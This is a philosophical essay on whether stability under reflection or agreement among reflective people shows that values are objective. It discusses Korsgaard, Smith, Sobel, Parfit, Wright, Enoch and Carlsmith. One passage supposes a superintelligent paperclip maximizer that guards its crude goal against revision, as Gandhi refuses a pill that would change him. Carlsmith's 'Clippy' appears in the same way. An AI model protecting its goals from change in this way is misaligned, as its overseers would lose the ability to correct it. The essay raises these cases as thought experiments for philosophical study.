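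A realist might say instead that the eccentrics are missing a fact. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whatever we now care about, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses his Tuesday example to question whether great intelligence is compatible with every goal. Bostrom, quoted by Petersen, answers that Parfit's man might be excellent at achieving his ends and still lack some sensitivity to objective reasons.

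The realist may be right that such reasons exist. But if the procedure of reflection included informing Caligula that suffering is bad, it would have the same problem as Wright's kind and fair judge, because whoever set it up would already need to know some moral truths. Caligula might also accept the information without caring about it.

### Whether reflection commits everyone to valuing humanity

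Christine Korsgaard has a more ambitious reason for denying the first premise. She is a Kantian constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists hold that moral reasons come from our nature as rational agents and not from our desires, and so bind every rational being. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to derive morality from reflection in roughly these steps:

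- A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, she needs some description of herself that she values, such as nurse, friend or mother. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
- She can question any particular practical identity, but without any at all she would have no reasons. She needs one because she is human, which for Korsgaard means a creature that reflects on what to do.
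- So whenever she treats something as a reason, she is treating her own humanity as valuable.
- Reasons are by nature public, in that people can share them. So she can't consistently value humanity in herself and not in others.

If this works, a Caligula who reflected properly would find that he was already committed to valuing his victims. Moral values would then be the same from every rational standpoint, though still not stance-independent.

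G. A. Cohen answered Korsgaard in the same book with the example of an idealized Mafioso who cares nothing for treating others as he would like to be treated, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When he has to do something horrible and is tempted to shirk it, he reproaches himself and carries on, just as a decent person might when tempted to break a promise. He has considered his code and endorses it. If reflective endorsement creates obligations, he seems to be obliged to do the horrible thing.

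Korsgaard accepts that in a sense he does. But she thinks his endorsement of his code is unstable because he stopped reflecting too soon. One of the rules of reflection is to continue until no further question arises. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity does. Her other arguments would then lead him to value everyone's humanity and leave the Mafia.

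This reply depends on the last two steps of her argument, and both are open to doubt. A man who loves paintings needs his eyesight, but it doesn't follow that he values eyesight in itself, and he might stop caring about it if he lost interest in art. Similarly, Caligula needs his power of reflection to pursue suffering and may value it only for that. The last step is doubtful because Caligula can understand that his victim has a reason to want him to stop without treating it as a reason of his own. Gibbard introduced Caligula in response to Korsgaard to make much the same point. Enoch has added that if being an agent did commit Caligula to morality, he could ask why he should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks the commitment.

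### Whether coherence would reform crude goals

Petersen offers a different argument against the first premise, at least for machines. He asks what counts as a paperclip. Do staples count, or C-clamps? What about a clip only 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap when used? Would a clip still count if all the paper and all the people had been turned into paperclips, so that nobody could ever use it? A superintelligence trying to make as many paperclips as possible would need answers to these questions. Programmers couldn't supply them all in advance, so the superintelligence would have to learn the details of its own final goal.

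It is hard to see how a machine could learn a new fundamental goal. If it changes its goal for a reason, it must be applying some further standard, which then looks like its real goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet when Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, people think he has changed his fundamental values for the better.

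Petersen proposes coherence as the further standard, which is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. If a goal both requires and rules out clips under 20 nanometres long, the machine must revise it. The machine must also fit its goals to its beliefs about the world, so it can't aim to make paperclips from a material it knows doesn't exist.

He then argues that a machine reasoning in this way would arrive at ethics. A coherent plan requires cooperation from whoever will carry it out later, which Hortense lacks. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the machine will aim all its successors at its own goal. It will also see that its designers aimed it at theirs, so it will consider their purposes when working out its own goal and conclude that they wanted useful paperclips. Even if the designer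 was a mad scientist bent on revenge, there is no sharp boundary between her goals and other people's, so the machine will end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search for coherence is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The argument seems weakest when it extends to the agent's designers. An agent cares what its successors want because their wants affect whether it will get what it wants now, and what its designers wanted can't affect this in the same way. A person can learn that natural selection shaped her desires because they led her ancestors to reproduce, and still see no reason to have more children. The machine might use its designers' intentions to settle what "paperclip" means, but it would then protect the goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Coherence also doesn't determine which of two conflicting goals to give up, so Caligula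 could make all the goals he knows of coherent by discarding everyone else's.

Petersen admits that a simple goal might not need to be learned, for example if someone could specify a paperclip completely by its alloy, shape and size. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That estimate may matter a great deal in deciding how much to spend on AI safety. But the objection to defining objectivity as stability succeeds if even one stable paperclip maximizer is possible, which Petersen's estimate easily allows.

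### Accepting that the eccentrics make no mistake

Street thinks that some eccentrics could keep their values after reflection. On her view, a person's reasons depend on the values he starts from, so an ideally coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people. His victims would have equally good reason to escape, and everyone else would have reason to stop him, but none of them could truthfully say that he had misjudged his own reasons.

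Many people find this hard to accept. According to a commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), one of Street's replies is to separate moral reasons from a person's overall reasons. People who are sure that torture is immoral may then be right, even if Caligula has no overall reason to avoid what is immoral. The commenter notes that Caligula would plausibly not be morally good whatever anyone's attitudes were, so moral truths now seem to be independent of attitudes, even though reasons are not. Someone could accept this and keep an objective morality, but some perfectly rational agents would have no reason to follow it.

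Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who finds views like Street's fairly plausible, worries that they leave out the authority of morality. He imagines a paperclip maximizer called Clippy, who would still want paperclips after reflecting exhaustively and understanding every non-normative fact. After the same process, you would still care about things like joy, love and beauty. In his example, you and Clippy reach an empty planet that neither of you is willing to share. On such a view, an impartial observer would see no more at stake than in a fight between Clippy and Staply, who wants staples. You can insist that "good" in your language refers to joy and love whatever Clippy wants, but Clippy can also insist that its own word refers to paperclips whatever you want.

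Carlsmith compares this with finding a group of bored men beating a homeless man in an alley. He imagines telling them to stop. This would be a command, not a report that he dislikes what they are doing or advice that they would regret it if they understood themselves better. Such advice might be false, since one of the men could be as coherent as Caligula, and even if it were true, it would be the wrong kind of thing to say. Carlsmith follows Stephen Darwall in using Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want on reflection, his friends can advise him to have it, but his mistake doesn't obviously give them the authority to order him to. The men in the alley, however, are not free to continue, whatever they would want on reflection.

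Realism doesn't automatically supply this authority either. Suppose pleasure is the only objective value. Someone could then truthfully tell the men and Clippy that they are failing to maximize it, but this sounds like more advice. Carlsmith infers that what views like Street's lack may not be objective value as such. If so, Clippy's stability threatens moral authority less than it first appears to, because proving Clippy mistaken would not have established that authority.

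Carlsmith tentatively suggests that part of the authority comes from norms that many kinds of agents have reason to adopt and enforce, because the norms let agents pursue very different aims without destroying one another. On this view, telling the men to stop means treating them as members of a community that lives by such norms. He admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating. The account also works best for agents who need one another's cooperation. A Clippy strong enough to take the planet without a fight might have nothing to gain from the norms, and Caligula would want to prevent the peace they are meant to secure.

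## Whether agreement among people who reflect shows objectivity

Caligula and Clippy could keep their aims through any amount of reflection, but few others would acquire those aims by reflecting. So perhaps the proposal should instead say that a value is objective if everyone who reflected fully and carefully would come to hold it, whatever they valued at the start. The conviction that slavery is wrong might pass this test. A preference for vanilla seems to fail it, since people who prefer chocolate can reflect indefinitely without changing their minds.

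### Smith's argument from reasons

Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for a test of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out what Smith means by full rationality. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs and every relevant true one. She imagines her options adequately, makes no mistakes about means and ends, isn't depressed or apathetic, and wants her desires to be coherent and justified. Smith claimed that there are reasons for action only if all such agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

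The description of a fully rational agent doesn't specify what she must end up wanting. Otherwise, anyone could guarantee agreement by calling people rational only if they reached the approved conclusions. As Lillehammer points out, Smith's claim is interesting only if we can imagine people deliberating properly and still wanting different things.

One of Smith's arguments starts from disagreement. Suppose a woman says there is a reason to keep promises even when it is inconvenient, and her brother denies it. They seem to contradict each other. But if she means only that she would want to keep them after reflection, and he means only that he wouldn't, both could be right. Smith concluded that people who argue about reasons presuppose an answer that is the same for everyone. He also argued that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on the desires she happened to start with,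 and he thought reasons that arbitrary could not justify an action.

Sobel rejects both arguments. The woman and her brother can argue about whether *he* has a reason to keep his promise, and both will then be talking about what he would want if he deliberated properly. They can be right or wrong about this, just as they can be about what red wine does to the body. As for arbitrariness, a liking for chocolate gives someone a good reason to choose it, though she could be rational without that liking. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons are like this. He grants that such reasons probably can't bind every rational agent in the way many people think moral reasons do. So Smith's argument may show what moral reasons would require, even if it fails for reasons in general.

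The requirement also has an odd consequence when someone follows Smith's procedure faultlessly and then learns that other rational agents reached different desires. On Sobel's reading, she has no reasons at all. If the ideally coherent Caligula is one of these agents, his victims have no reason to escape, because he would not want to escape if he were in their place.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith no longer thinks the appeal to convergence can succeed. He explains that he adopted it because desires can't be true or false, so he needed some other way for them to be non-arbitrary, and convergence seemed to provide one without mysterious moral facts. He still believes that moral requirements apply to every reflective agent, but he now hopes to derive them from what it is to be an agent, a strategy that resembles Korsgaard's.

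### Tastes and ideals

Sharing a desire can mean different things. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome, but only you want that slice for yourself. Smith meant agreement about what to want for oneself in the same circumstances. Agreement can also be more or less specific. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or both may just want to hear music. Perhaps every rational agent wants to avoid mistakes, but agreement this general settles no moral question. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence could answer every disagreement by describing the desires in more general terms.

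Smith has a good answer to the objection that nobody expects reflection to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream. He treats a preference as part of a person's circumstances, and rational agents can agree about what to do in those circumstances without sharing the preference. Smith prefers beer to wine, for example, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with excellent wine would give him a reason to go there.

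Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. He calls attitudes of the second kind ideals. This distinction separates the preference for vanilla from the conviction about slavery better than stability does. The woman who holds both is happy to eat chocolate if she comes to prefer it, but she doesn't want anyone to own slaves even if she comes to approve of slavery. However, having an ideal doesn't make its object valuable, since Caligula's devotion to suffering may be an ideal too.

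Sobel infers that full convergence would require everyone to agree about which attitudes are tastes and to share all their ideals, which is much more than agreeing about morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, but don't think badly dressed people are immoral or irrational. Full rationality would have to remove personal ideals like this, and Sobel doesn't see why it would.

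### Parfit's hope and Nozick's invariance

Parfit also hoped for convergence, but he was a realist and did not think agreement made anything true. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about reasons and morality if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He needed a claim like this because he thought we can simply see some basic truths about reasons. If equally well-placed people found opposite claims obvious, it would be hard to believe that any of them could see such truths.

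Parfit supported his hope by arguing that the best versions of three rival moral theories coincide. But the philosophers who developed those theories read one another and share much of their moral culture, so their agreement would be weak evidence that someone like Caligula would agree too. Self-interest plausibly counts as a distorting influence, because it also distorts people's judgement about ordinary facts. But if we counted an upbringing as distorting just because it led someone away from Parfit's conclusions, the claim that people would agree in the absence of distorting influences would be true by definition.

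Robert Nozick proposed a more general account in *Invariances* (2001), on which a fact is objective to the extent that it stays the same under certain changes of standpoint. His model was physics. Suppose a lamp flashes twice, five years apart, in the same place. An observer who travels past at 60% of the speed of light will measure 6.25 years between the flashes and a distance of 3.75 light-years. The two observers disagree about the time and the distance, but both get the same result for the combination

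√(time² − distance²),

because √(5² − 0²) and √(6.25² − 3.75²) are both 5. Nozick thought that invariance explains why people in different positions can agree about objective facts, and so is more basic than their agreement.

In ethics, it is hard to decide which changes a judgement must survive to count as objective. If it only has to stay the same when two people swap places, "I may rob you but you may not rob me" fails, but Caligula's aim passes because he counts his own suffering along with everyone else's. If it has to stay the same under any change in a person's values, then probably no moral judgement passes, because Caligula's values are among the possible ones. Physicists can choose between sets of changes by seeing which yields theories that predict well, but moral philosophers have no test that they all accept.

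### Convincing others and resisting their arguments

Decision theorists have formalized the difference between one person's stability and general agreement. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the person who makes it can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They compare objective rationality to having a proof, and subjective rationality to holding a set of opinions from which nobody can derive a contradiction.

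Their model concerns choices under uncertainty. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world, and a person with limited evidence may have a whole set of priors, *C*, that she can't rule out. Let E*ₚ*[*f*] be the expected utility of option *f* according to prior *p*. Given certain axioms, the two kinds of rationality take these forms:

- It is objectively rational to choose *f* over *g* if and only if E*ₚ*[*f*] ≥ E*ₚ*[*g*] for every *p* in *C*. This is the unanimity rule.
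- It is subjectively rational to choose *f* over *g* if and only if the lowest value of E*ₚ*[*f*] in *C* is at least as high as the lowest value of E*ₚ*[*g*]. This is the maximin rule.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the evidence shows only that between 30% and 60% of them are red. A bet on either colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. If each dollar is worth the same to the bettor, the bet on red is worth between $30 and $60, and the bet on black between $40 and $70.

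| Options | Choice by unanimity | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, or a certain $25 | Bet on red | Bet on red |
| Bet on red, or a certain $40 | None | The certain $40 |
| Bet on red, or bet on black | None | Bet on black |

Anyone who accepts the evidence must agree that the bet on red is better than $25, because it is worth at least $30. Nobody can prove that it is better or worse than $40, since that depends on whether more than 40% of the balls are red. Someone who must choose between the bet and $40 will take the $40 if she follows maximin, because the bet might be worth only $30.

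Maximin follows from an axiom called Caution, under which she prefers a sure thing unless the evidence shows that the gamble is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this assumption is demanding. Without it, one person might settle on a probability of 0.5, value the bet at $50 and take it, while another might settle on 0.35 and refuse it. Each could answer everything the other said, so both opinions would be stable, like Ruth and Tom's conflicting opinions about boiled eggs.

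One person's stability under reflection therefore corresponds to the weaker notion. If an attitude would survive every argument, nobody can argue its holder out of it, but she may still be unable to convince anyone else of it. The ideally coherent Caligula is subjectively rational in this sense, yet his victims would find nothing persuasive in his outlook.

Even the stronger notion falls short of stance-independence. Gilboa and colleagues say that "intersubjective" would be more exact than "objective", because they make no claim about truth. Their model also uses a single measure of utility, so it covers uncertainty about probabilities but not about what is worth wanting. To apply it to values, we could replace the set of priors with a set of standpoints and call one thing objectively better than another if it ranks higher from every standpoint. Objectivity then depends on which standpoints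 we include. If the urn might contain only 20% red balls, the bet on red might be worth only $20, and preferring it to $25 would no longer be objectively rational. Similarly, a panel that unanimously condemned torture would no longer be unanimous if Caligula joined it.

### Sugar and truths out of reach

People can agree on a value after reflection even if that value is not stance-independent. Nearly everyone likes sweet things, including newborn babies, and most people can learn all about tooth decay and still enjoy cake. Yet hardly anyone thinks that sweetness is delicious regardless of how anyone feels about it. Cats cannot taste sweetness, and they are not missing a fact about what is worth eating. People like sugar because it provides energy, and ancestors who sought out ripe fruit did well.

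Smith could reply that a liking for sugar is only a taste, since we wouldn't want to go on eating sugar if we lost it, and that the test should apply only to ideals. This answers the sugar example, but people could share an ideal for the same kind of reason. Suppose evolution had given everyone a firm conviction that the suffering of other species doesn't matter, and people would want to keep this conviction even if they could lose it. Reflection might then lead everyone to the same ideal, even though the animals would suffer just as much.

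Convergence isn't necessary for objectivity either. A chimpanzee will never discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a moral realist can likewise think that cruelty is wrong even if some minds could never recognize this. Parfit's answer was to count only people who can follow the arguments. This works for arithmetic because a chimpanzee's limitations also show up elsewhere, such as when it has to count a large pile of stones. But Caligula follows every argument and predicts his victims' feelings perfectly. If he lacks a capacity to detect moral facts, the only sign of it is that he disagrees with us. His case therefore doesn't meet Wright's condition of cognitive command, which says we should be able to know in advance that someone has gone wrong.

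### What has to explain the agreement

Agreement could still be evidence of objectivity without being necessary or sufficient for it. As with stability, it counts as evidence only if it is more likely when a value is objective than when it isn't. Creatures with the same biology may well agree even when nothing objective explains their agreement, as with the taste for sugar. How much agreement shows therefore depends on what produced it. If ten witnesses describe an accident in the same way, their agreement is strong evidence if they formed their opinions separately, and much weaker evidence if they all read about it in the same newspaper.

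Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several explanations of existing moral agreement that don't depend on anyone having found the truth. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. People also conform to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy for much of the 19th century, until the US government pressured it intensely. In 1890 its president reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people may agree because they have not reflected much. Further reflection could move their views apart, just as two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

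Moral progress may be weaker evidence of objectivity than it seems. Smith was optimistic about convergence largely because moral argument has tended to bring people to agree, as it did about slavery. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread through a wave of change that could easily have gone another way, because industrial societies with such values prosper, or because trade and the fear of war encourage conformity. They add that we judge past changes by the values those changes gave us, so it isn't surprising that history seems to have moved in the right direction.

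These explanations don't rule out that people also learned something. Many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, but this doesn't explain why opponents of slavery in Britain had come to think it wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when people start far apart, think separately and have something to lose by agreeing. If an argument persuades a slaveholder to free his slaves, that is better evidence for its conclusion than if it persuades someone who never owned any. A bargain is no evidence, because two people can agree about what to do without persuading each other about what matters. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

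Most realists think slavery could not have failed to be wrong, so it doesn't help them much to ask whether people would still have turned against it if it had not been wrong. The answers to sums could not have been different either, and we trust agreement about those because we can check the methods, for example by counting apples. Many of the methods people use in moral reflection, such as correcting factual errors, looking for inconsistencies and trying to imagine how things are for someone else, are also reliable elsewhere. But as Caligula's case suggests, these methods lead human beings to the same moral conclusions only with the help of concerns they already have, such as a dislike of seeing others suffer.

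So agreement among careful human beings is good evidence of what their shared concerns imply. That is enough for a constructivist like Hopster, who asks only that a judgement follow from a wide range of outlooks. A realist also has to argue that people have those concerns partly because suffering really is bad, and that the fact that such concerns helped their ancestors live in groups would not have been enough to produce them. The agreement can't establish this, because it is what both explanations are meant to explain.

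### Whether human values would converge

Nobody has observed people after full reflection, so opinions about convergence are largely guesses. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, describes a range of possibilities and declines to choose between them:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings discover them and come to have similar preferences.
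2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings have some part of their minds that finds them motivating. That part doesn't fully control what they do, so they share moral values but also keep values of their own.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there is a right way to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There isn't a right way to do this either, but each person's reflection would settle on one result, which she can reasonably call her real values.
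5. Reflection doesn't settle even for one person. Where she ends up might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she started.
6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

The first possibility would lead to almost universal agreement, and the second to partial agreement. Under the fourth, everyone's values could be perfectly stable and still all differ. A commenter on *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives* observes that most intelligent beings might have similar preferences for other reasons, such as evolution, so agreement would not prove the first possibility. Another suggests that humans might agree with one another even if intelligent beings in general would not.

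Lukas Gloor argues against moral realism, but he has described a kind of agreement that would change his mind. He calls it One Compelling Axiology, an axiology being a theory of what is valuable. It would exist if nearly all philosophically inclined people, reflecting under ideal conditions with every aid they could coherently ask for, accepted the same highly specific account of what it is to do good for others. The account would have to cover which beings matter, what makes their lives go well and whether it is good to create new ones. Gloor doubts that this would happen, because several coherent theories of well-being contradict one another and each appeals strongly to some thoughtful people. If it did happen, someone who wanted to do good would have little reason to prefer her present opinion to the shared one. She could adopt the shared view without deciding whether the agreement came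 from moral facts or from human nature.

Carlsmith calls robust convergence among human beings a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky has argued that a future would be worthless if its inhabitants lost the capacity for boredom and repeated one perfect experience forever, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such a future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, may have the same education, friends and style of thinking. Yet with unlimited power, Carlsmith says, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. He quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral views that agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and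 West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill are similarly pessimistic. They argue that if there are no stance-independent moral facts, reflection leaves too many questions open for people to answer them all the same way. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

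Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, which requires far more agreement than most moral judgements do. Classical and negative utilitarians want opposite things for the universe, but both condemn slavery because of the misery it causes. People may well come to agree that slavery is wrong without ever agreeing on the best kind of happiness. The repaired test would then have to consider values one at a time, and the more precisely someone described a value, the less likely it would be to pass.

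Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if there are stance-independent moral facts, but still far from certain. The correct view would probably strike most people as strange, perhaps even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people, they might avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, and if moral beliefs don't motivate, people might learn the truth and carry on as before. A realist can therefore expect much lasting disagreement about how to live, even among people with excellent advice and plenty of time to think.

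## How beliefs differ from preferences

A person can keep a preference through any amount of reflection, and a whole species can share one, as with the taste for sugar. If beliefs and preferences are different kinds of attitude, then something other than stability or popularity probably separates them. Philosophers have proposed several criteria. Most of these separate a liking for vanilla from a belief about the weather, but it is much less clear how they classify the conviction that slavery is wrong.

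### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective should correct his record. The man should go back to the shop, since it would be absurd to change his list to say "margarine". A belief is like the detective's record, because it is at fault if it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopping list, because the remedy for a mismatch is to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

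In 1987, Michael Smith tried to explain this difference by how the two attitudes behave. A man's belief that there is butter in his basket tends to disappear when he looks and sees none, while his desire for butter in the basket tends to persist and to send him back to the shop. On this account, persisting despite contrary facts is a mark of desires, so the classifier reading, on which attitudes that survive reflection are beliefs, is nearly backwards. A true belief about the basket would also survive a look inside, but its survival depends on what is in the basket, unlike the desire's.

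David Copp and David Sobel objected in 2001 that many attitudes don't behave as Smith's account requires. A mother may still believe her son is innocent after watching a film of him committing the robbery. A man who learns he can't have a job may stop wanting it. Anscombe's view that beliefs and desires differ in what counts as a mistake seems better. The mother's belief is mistaken however long it lasts, and the man didn't correct an error when he stopped wanting the job.

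This version handles the easy cases well, but it doesn't settle the case of slavery. If the woman's conviction is a belief, it is mistaken unless slavery is wrong. But she can't check by looking in a basket, and an expressivist will deny that there is anything of the right kind to check. Her conviction also behaves like a desire, since learning that slavery still exists somewhere makes her want to end it rather than doubt that it is wrong. Some philosophers conclude that moral convictions have both directions of fit.

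### Being glad to dislike spinach

Enoch's *Why I Am an Objectivist about Ethics* (2014) distinguishes beliefs from preferences by whether a certain kind of remark is a joke. In one example, a child says he is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. This is a joke because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it, so if he liked it he would have no reason to avoid it. In another, a woman says she is glad she didn't grow up in the Middle Ages, because she would have thought that the sun goes round the earth, and it doesn't. She isn't joking, because whether the sun goes round the earth doesn't depend on what she believes. Enoch thinks moral remarks resemble the second example. Someone can seriously say she is glad she didn't grow up among slaveholders, because she would have thought slavery was fine.

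The test separates opposition to slavery from a taste for vanilla, but it isn't clear that it separates beliefs from preferences. It detects whether a person's objection to something depends on her having the attitude being tested, which is close to Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. The ideally coherent Caligula could sincerely say that he is glad he loves suffering, because otherwise he would have let his prisoners go. Football supporters say they are glad their parents didn't raise them to support the rival club, and it's often hard to tell how much they are joking.

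Some beliefs also produce the joke. Imagine a French driver who says she is glad she didn't grow up in England, because she would have driven on the left, and that's the wrong side of the road. She has a true belief about which side to drive on in France. Her remark is funny because the right side depends on the country, and she has forgotten that she would have been driving in England. So the test may be better at showing whether people treat something as the same from every standpoint than whether their attitude to it is a belief.

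A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Is Morality Preference?*, a forum thread, proposes a test of imagination. He says he can easily imagine having different preferences, even sending someone into slavery to avoid drinking a drop of lemon juice, because he only has to imagine being a bad person. But he can't imagine a world in which slavery is permissible. Another participant asks him to imagine a case where sending someone into slavery might be permissible, in which aliens with irresistible weapons will enslave everyone on Earth unless he picks one person for them to take home. Sending that person would put off the danger for 140 years.

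The reply shows that "slavery is wrong" needs exceptions, but it changes the circumstances rather than anyone's attitudes, so the commenter could restrict his claim to slavery for profit. A more damaging objection in the thread is that relativity and quantum mechanics once seemed unimaginable, yet they are correct. Caligula might also be just as unable to imagine a world in which suffering was worthless. The limits of what a person can imagine may only show which of her attitudes she holds most firmly.

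### Disagreement about rhubarb

Beliefs and tastes also seem to differ in how they should respond to disagreement. In the dispute about stewed rhubarb, Williamson finds it delicious and Wright finds its acidity highly disagreeable. On what Wright calls the ordinary view of such disputes, the two opinions really are incompatible (he calls this Contradiction), neither man need be at fault (Faultlessness), and each may rationally keep his opinion when he finds that the other won't change his (Sustainability).

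Sustainability is the one that concerns stability. Neither man has to become less confident, unlike the diner in Chamberlain's example, whose friends all worked out a different tip. In this respect a taste is more stable than an ordinary belief, because less can count against it.

According to Wright, Sustainability depends on Faultlessness. If one of the two men had to be mistaken, each would have to admit that it could as easily be himself, and would be conceited to assume otherwise. A moral realist who keeps her view despite disagreement therefore needs some sign that her opponents are the ones at fault, for instance that they profit from the practice they defend.

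The simplest way to protect Faultlessness is to say that the two men don't really disagree. On one view, each is only expressing pleasure or distaste. This view has the same problem with conditionals that Wright finds in expressivism about morals. On another view, each man means "by my standards". But then it would be odd to ask Williamson, "If rhubarb is delicious, how come nobody but you likes it?" People do ask such questions, and someone who struggles to answer often retreats to saying "well, I like it". That wouldn't be a retreat if they had meant only that from the start.

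There could instead be a fact about whether rhubarb is delicious. If the fact has nothing to do with how rhubarb tastes to anyone, neither man has any reason to think his palate detects it. If it depends on what well-qualified judges like, someone has to say what qualifies a person to judge rhubarb, and Wright doubts that anyone really believes in such qualifications for basic tastes.

When two men disagree about whether rhubarb is delicious, each has both a preference and an opinion. The preference is just that he likes or dislikes it, and one man can like what another dislikes without contradiction. His opinion that rhubarb is or isn't delicious is a stronger claim because it is open to challenge, but it is weaker than a belief about a tip because he can keep it when challenged. If Wright is right that the ordinary view can be coherent, some attitudes belong between ordinary beliefs and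 mere preferences. Moral convictions might be among them, but they don't fit there very well. People challenge moral opinions much more seriously than opinions about food, and few would say that nobody need be at fault in a dispute about slavery.

### Tastes that give reasons

The fact that preferences can't be correct or incorrect doesn't make them matter less. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, defends what he calls the Modest Claim: in matters of mere taste, a person's favouring something helps to give her a reason to choose it, even if nothing about the thing merits her favour. Someone who prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton has some reason to choose flannel. Sobel names Scanlon, Smith and several other prominent philosophers who deny the Modest Claim.

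Sobel asks what we would need to know to give a friend good advice. If she asks which whisky to order, we need to know what she likes, because the best choice for her depends on it. We wouldn't need to know this if one whisky were best for everyone. This is separate from respecting people's choices, which may lead us to let them choose their own whisky even if they choose badly.

One objection to the Modest Claim, drawn from Plato's *Euthyphro*, is that if God's approval could not make an act right, as most philosophers think, then nobody's approval can give anyone a reason to do anything. Sobel thinks this inference goes too far. The argument about God is convincing because we are already confident that torturing babies for fun is wrong, whatever God thinks of it, but we are not similarly confident that one whisky deserves to be liked more than another.

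Another reason is that the pleasure, rather than the liking, might be what makes flannel worth choosing. Whether this helps depends on what pleasure is. If a pleasure is a sensation that someone wants for its own sake, as some philosophers hold, then the person's attitude is still part of the explanation. Sobel compares crediting the pleasure alone to redescribing a satisfied desire as a single state and then claiming that desires have nothing to do with its value.

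The Modest Claim, like Railton's account of a person's good, assumes that the person understands her options. Stability under new information therefore helps determine whether a preference gives her a reason, but it doesn't make the preference a belief.

Sobel's claim is also compatible with a stance-independent morality, which suggests a better way to describe the woman's two attitudes. She has a reason to choose vanilla because she likes it. If a realist is right, she has a reason to oppose slavery because of what slavery is, and she would have that reason even if she didn't care. The two attitudes differ in what explains the reason, even though both could last for life.

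### Subhan and Obert

Yudkowsky wrote two dialogues in 2008 about whether this difference is real. One character, Obert, thinks there is reason to talk about morality as something distinct from what people want, and the other, Subhan, disagrees. Yudkowsky says neither character speaks for him.

Obert says he has no reason to doubt someone who says "I want a slice" of pie, but may well have reason to doubt someone who says "it is right that I should get a slice". Subhan answers that the second statement reminds Obert of one of his own wants, which is for hungry people to eat. Obert finds this psychologically unrealistic, because a person who is refused his rightful share feels indignation, which is different from the frustration of struggling with a stuck door. Subhan suggests that indignation evolved as a display to remind others of the consequences of offending the group.

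Obert then describes a German who hid Jews in his basement during the war. The man might have badly wanted to stay out of it and keep his family safe, and still have thought it his duty to hide the Jews. Subhan replies that duty may just be a want with a different emotional flavour. He can say this about any case, because he uses "want" for whatever moves a person to act. Even if this broad use is acceptable, he still needs to explain why only some wants involve a claim on other people. The man presumably thought his neighbours should have helped too, but he need not have thought they should share his taste in beer.

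Obert also asks why anyone would want to change what they want. A person who changes her mind about morality usually thinks she has learned something. Subhan thinks most such changes are about means. Someone who turns against communism may have read some Russian history and concluded that communism is a poor way to raise living standards, which she wanted to do all along. He challenges Obert to find a case where someone's ultimate ends changed.

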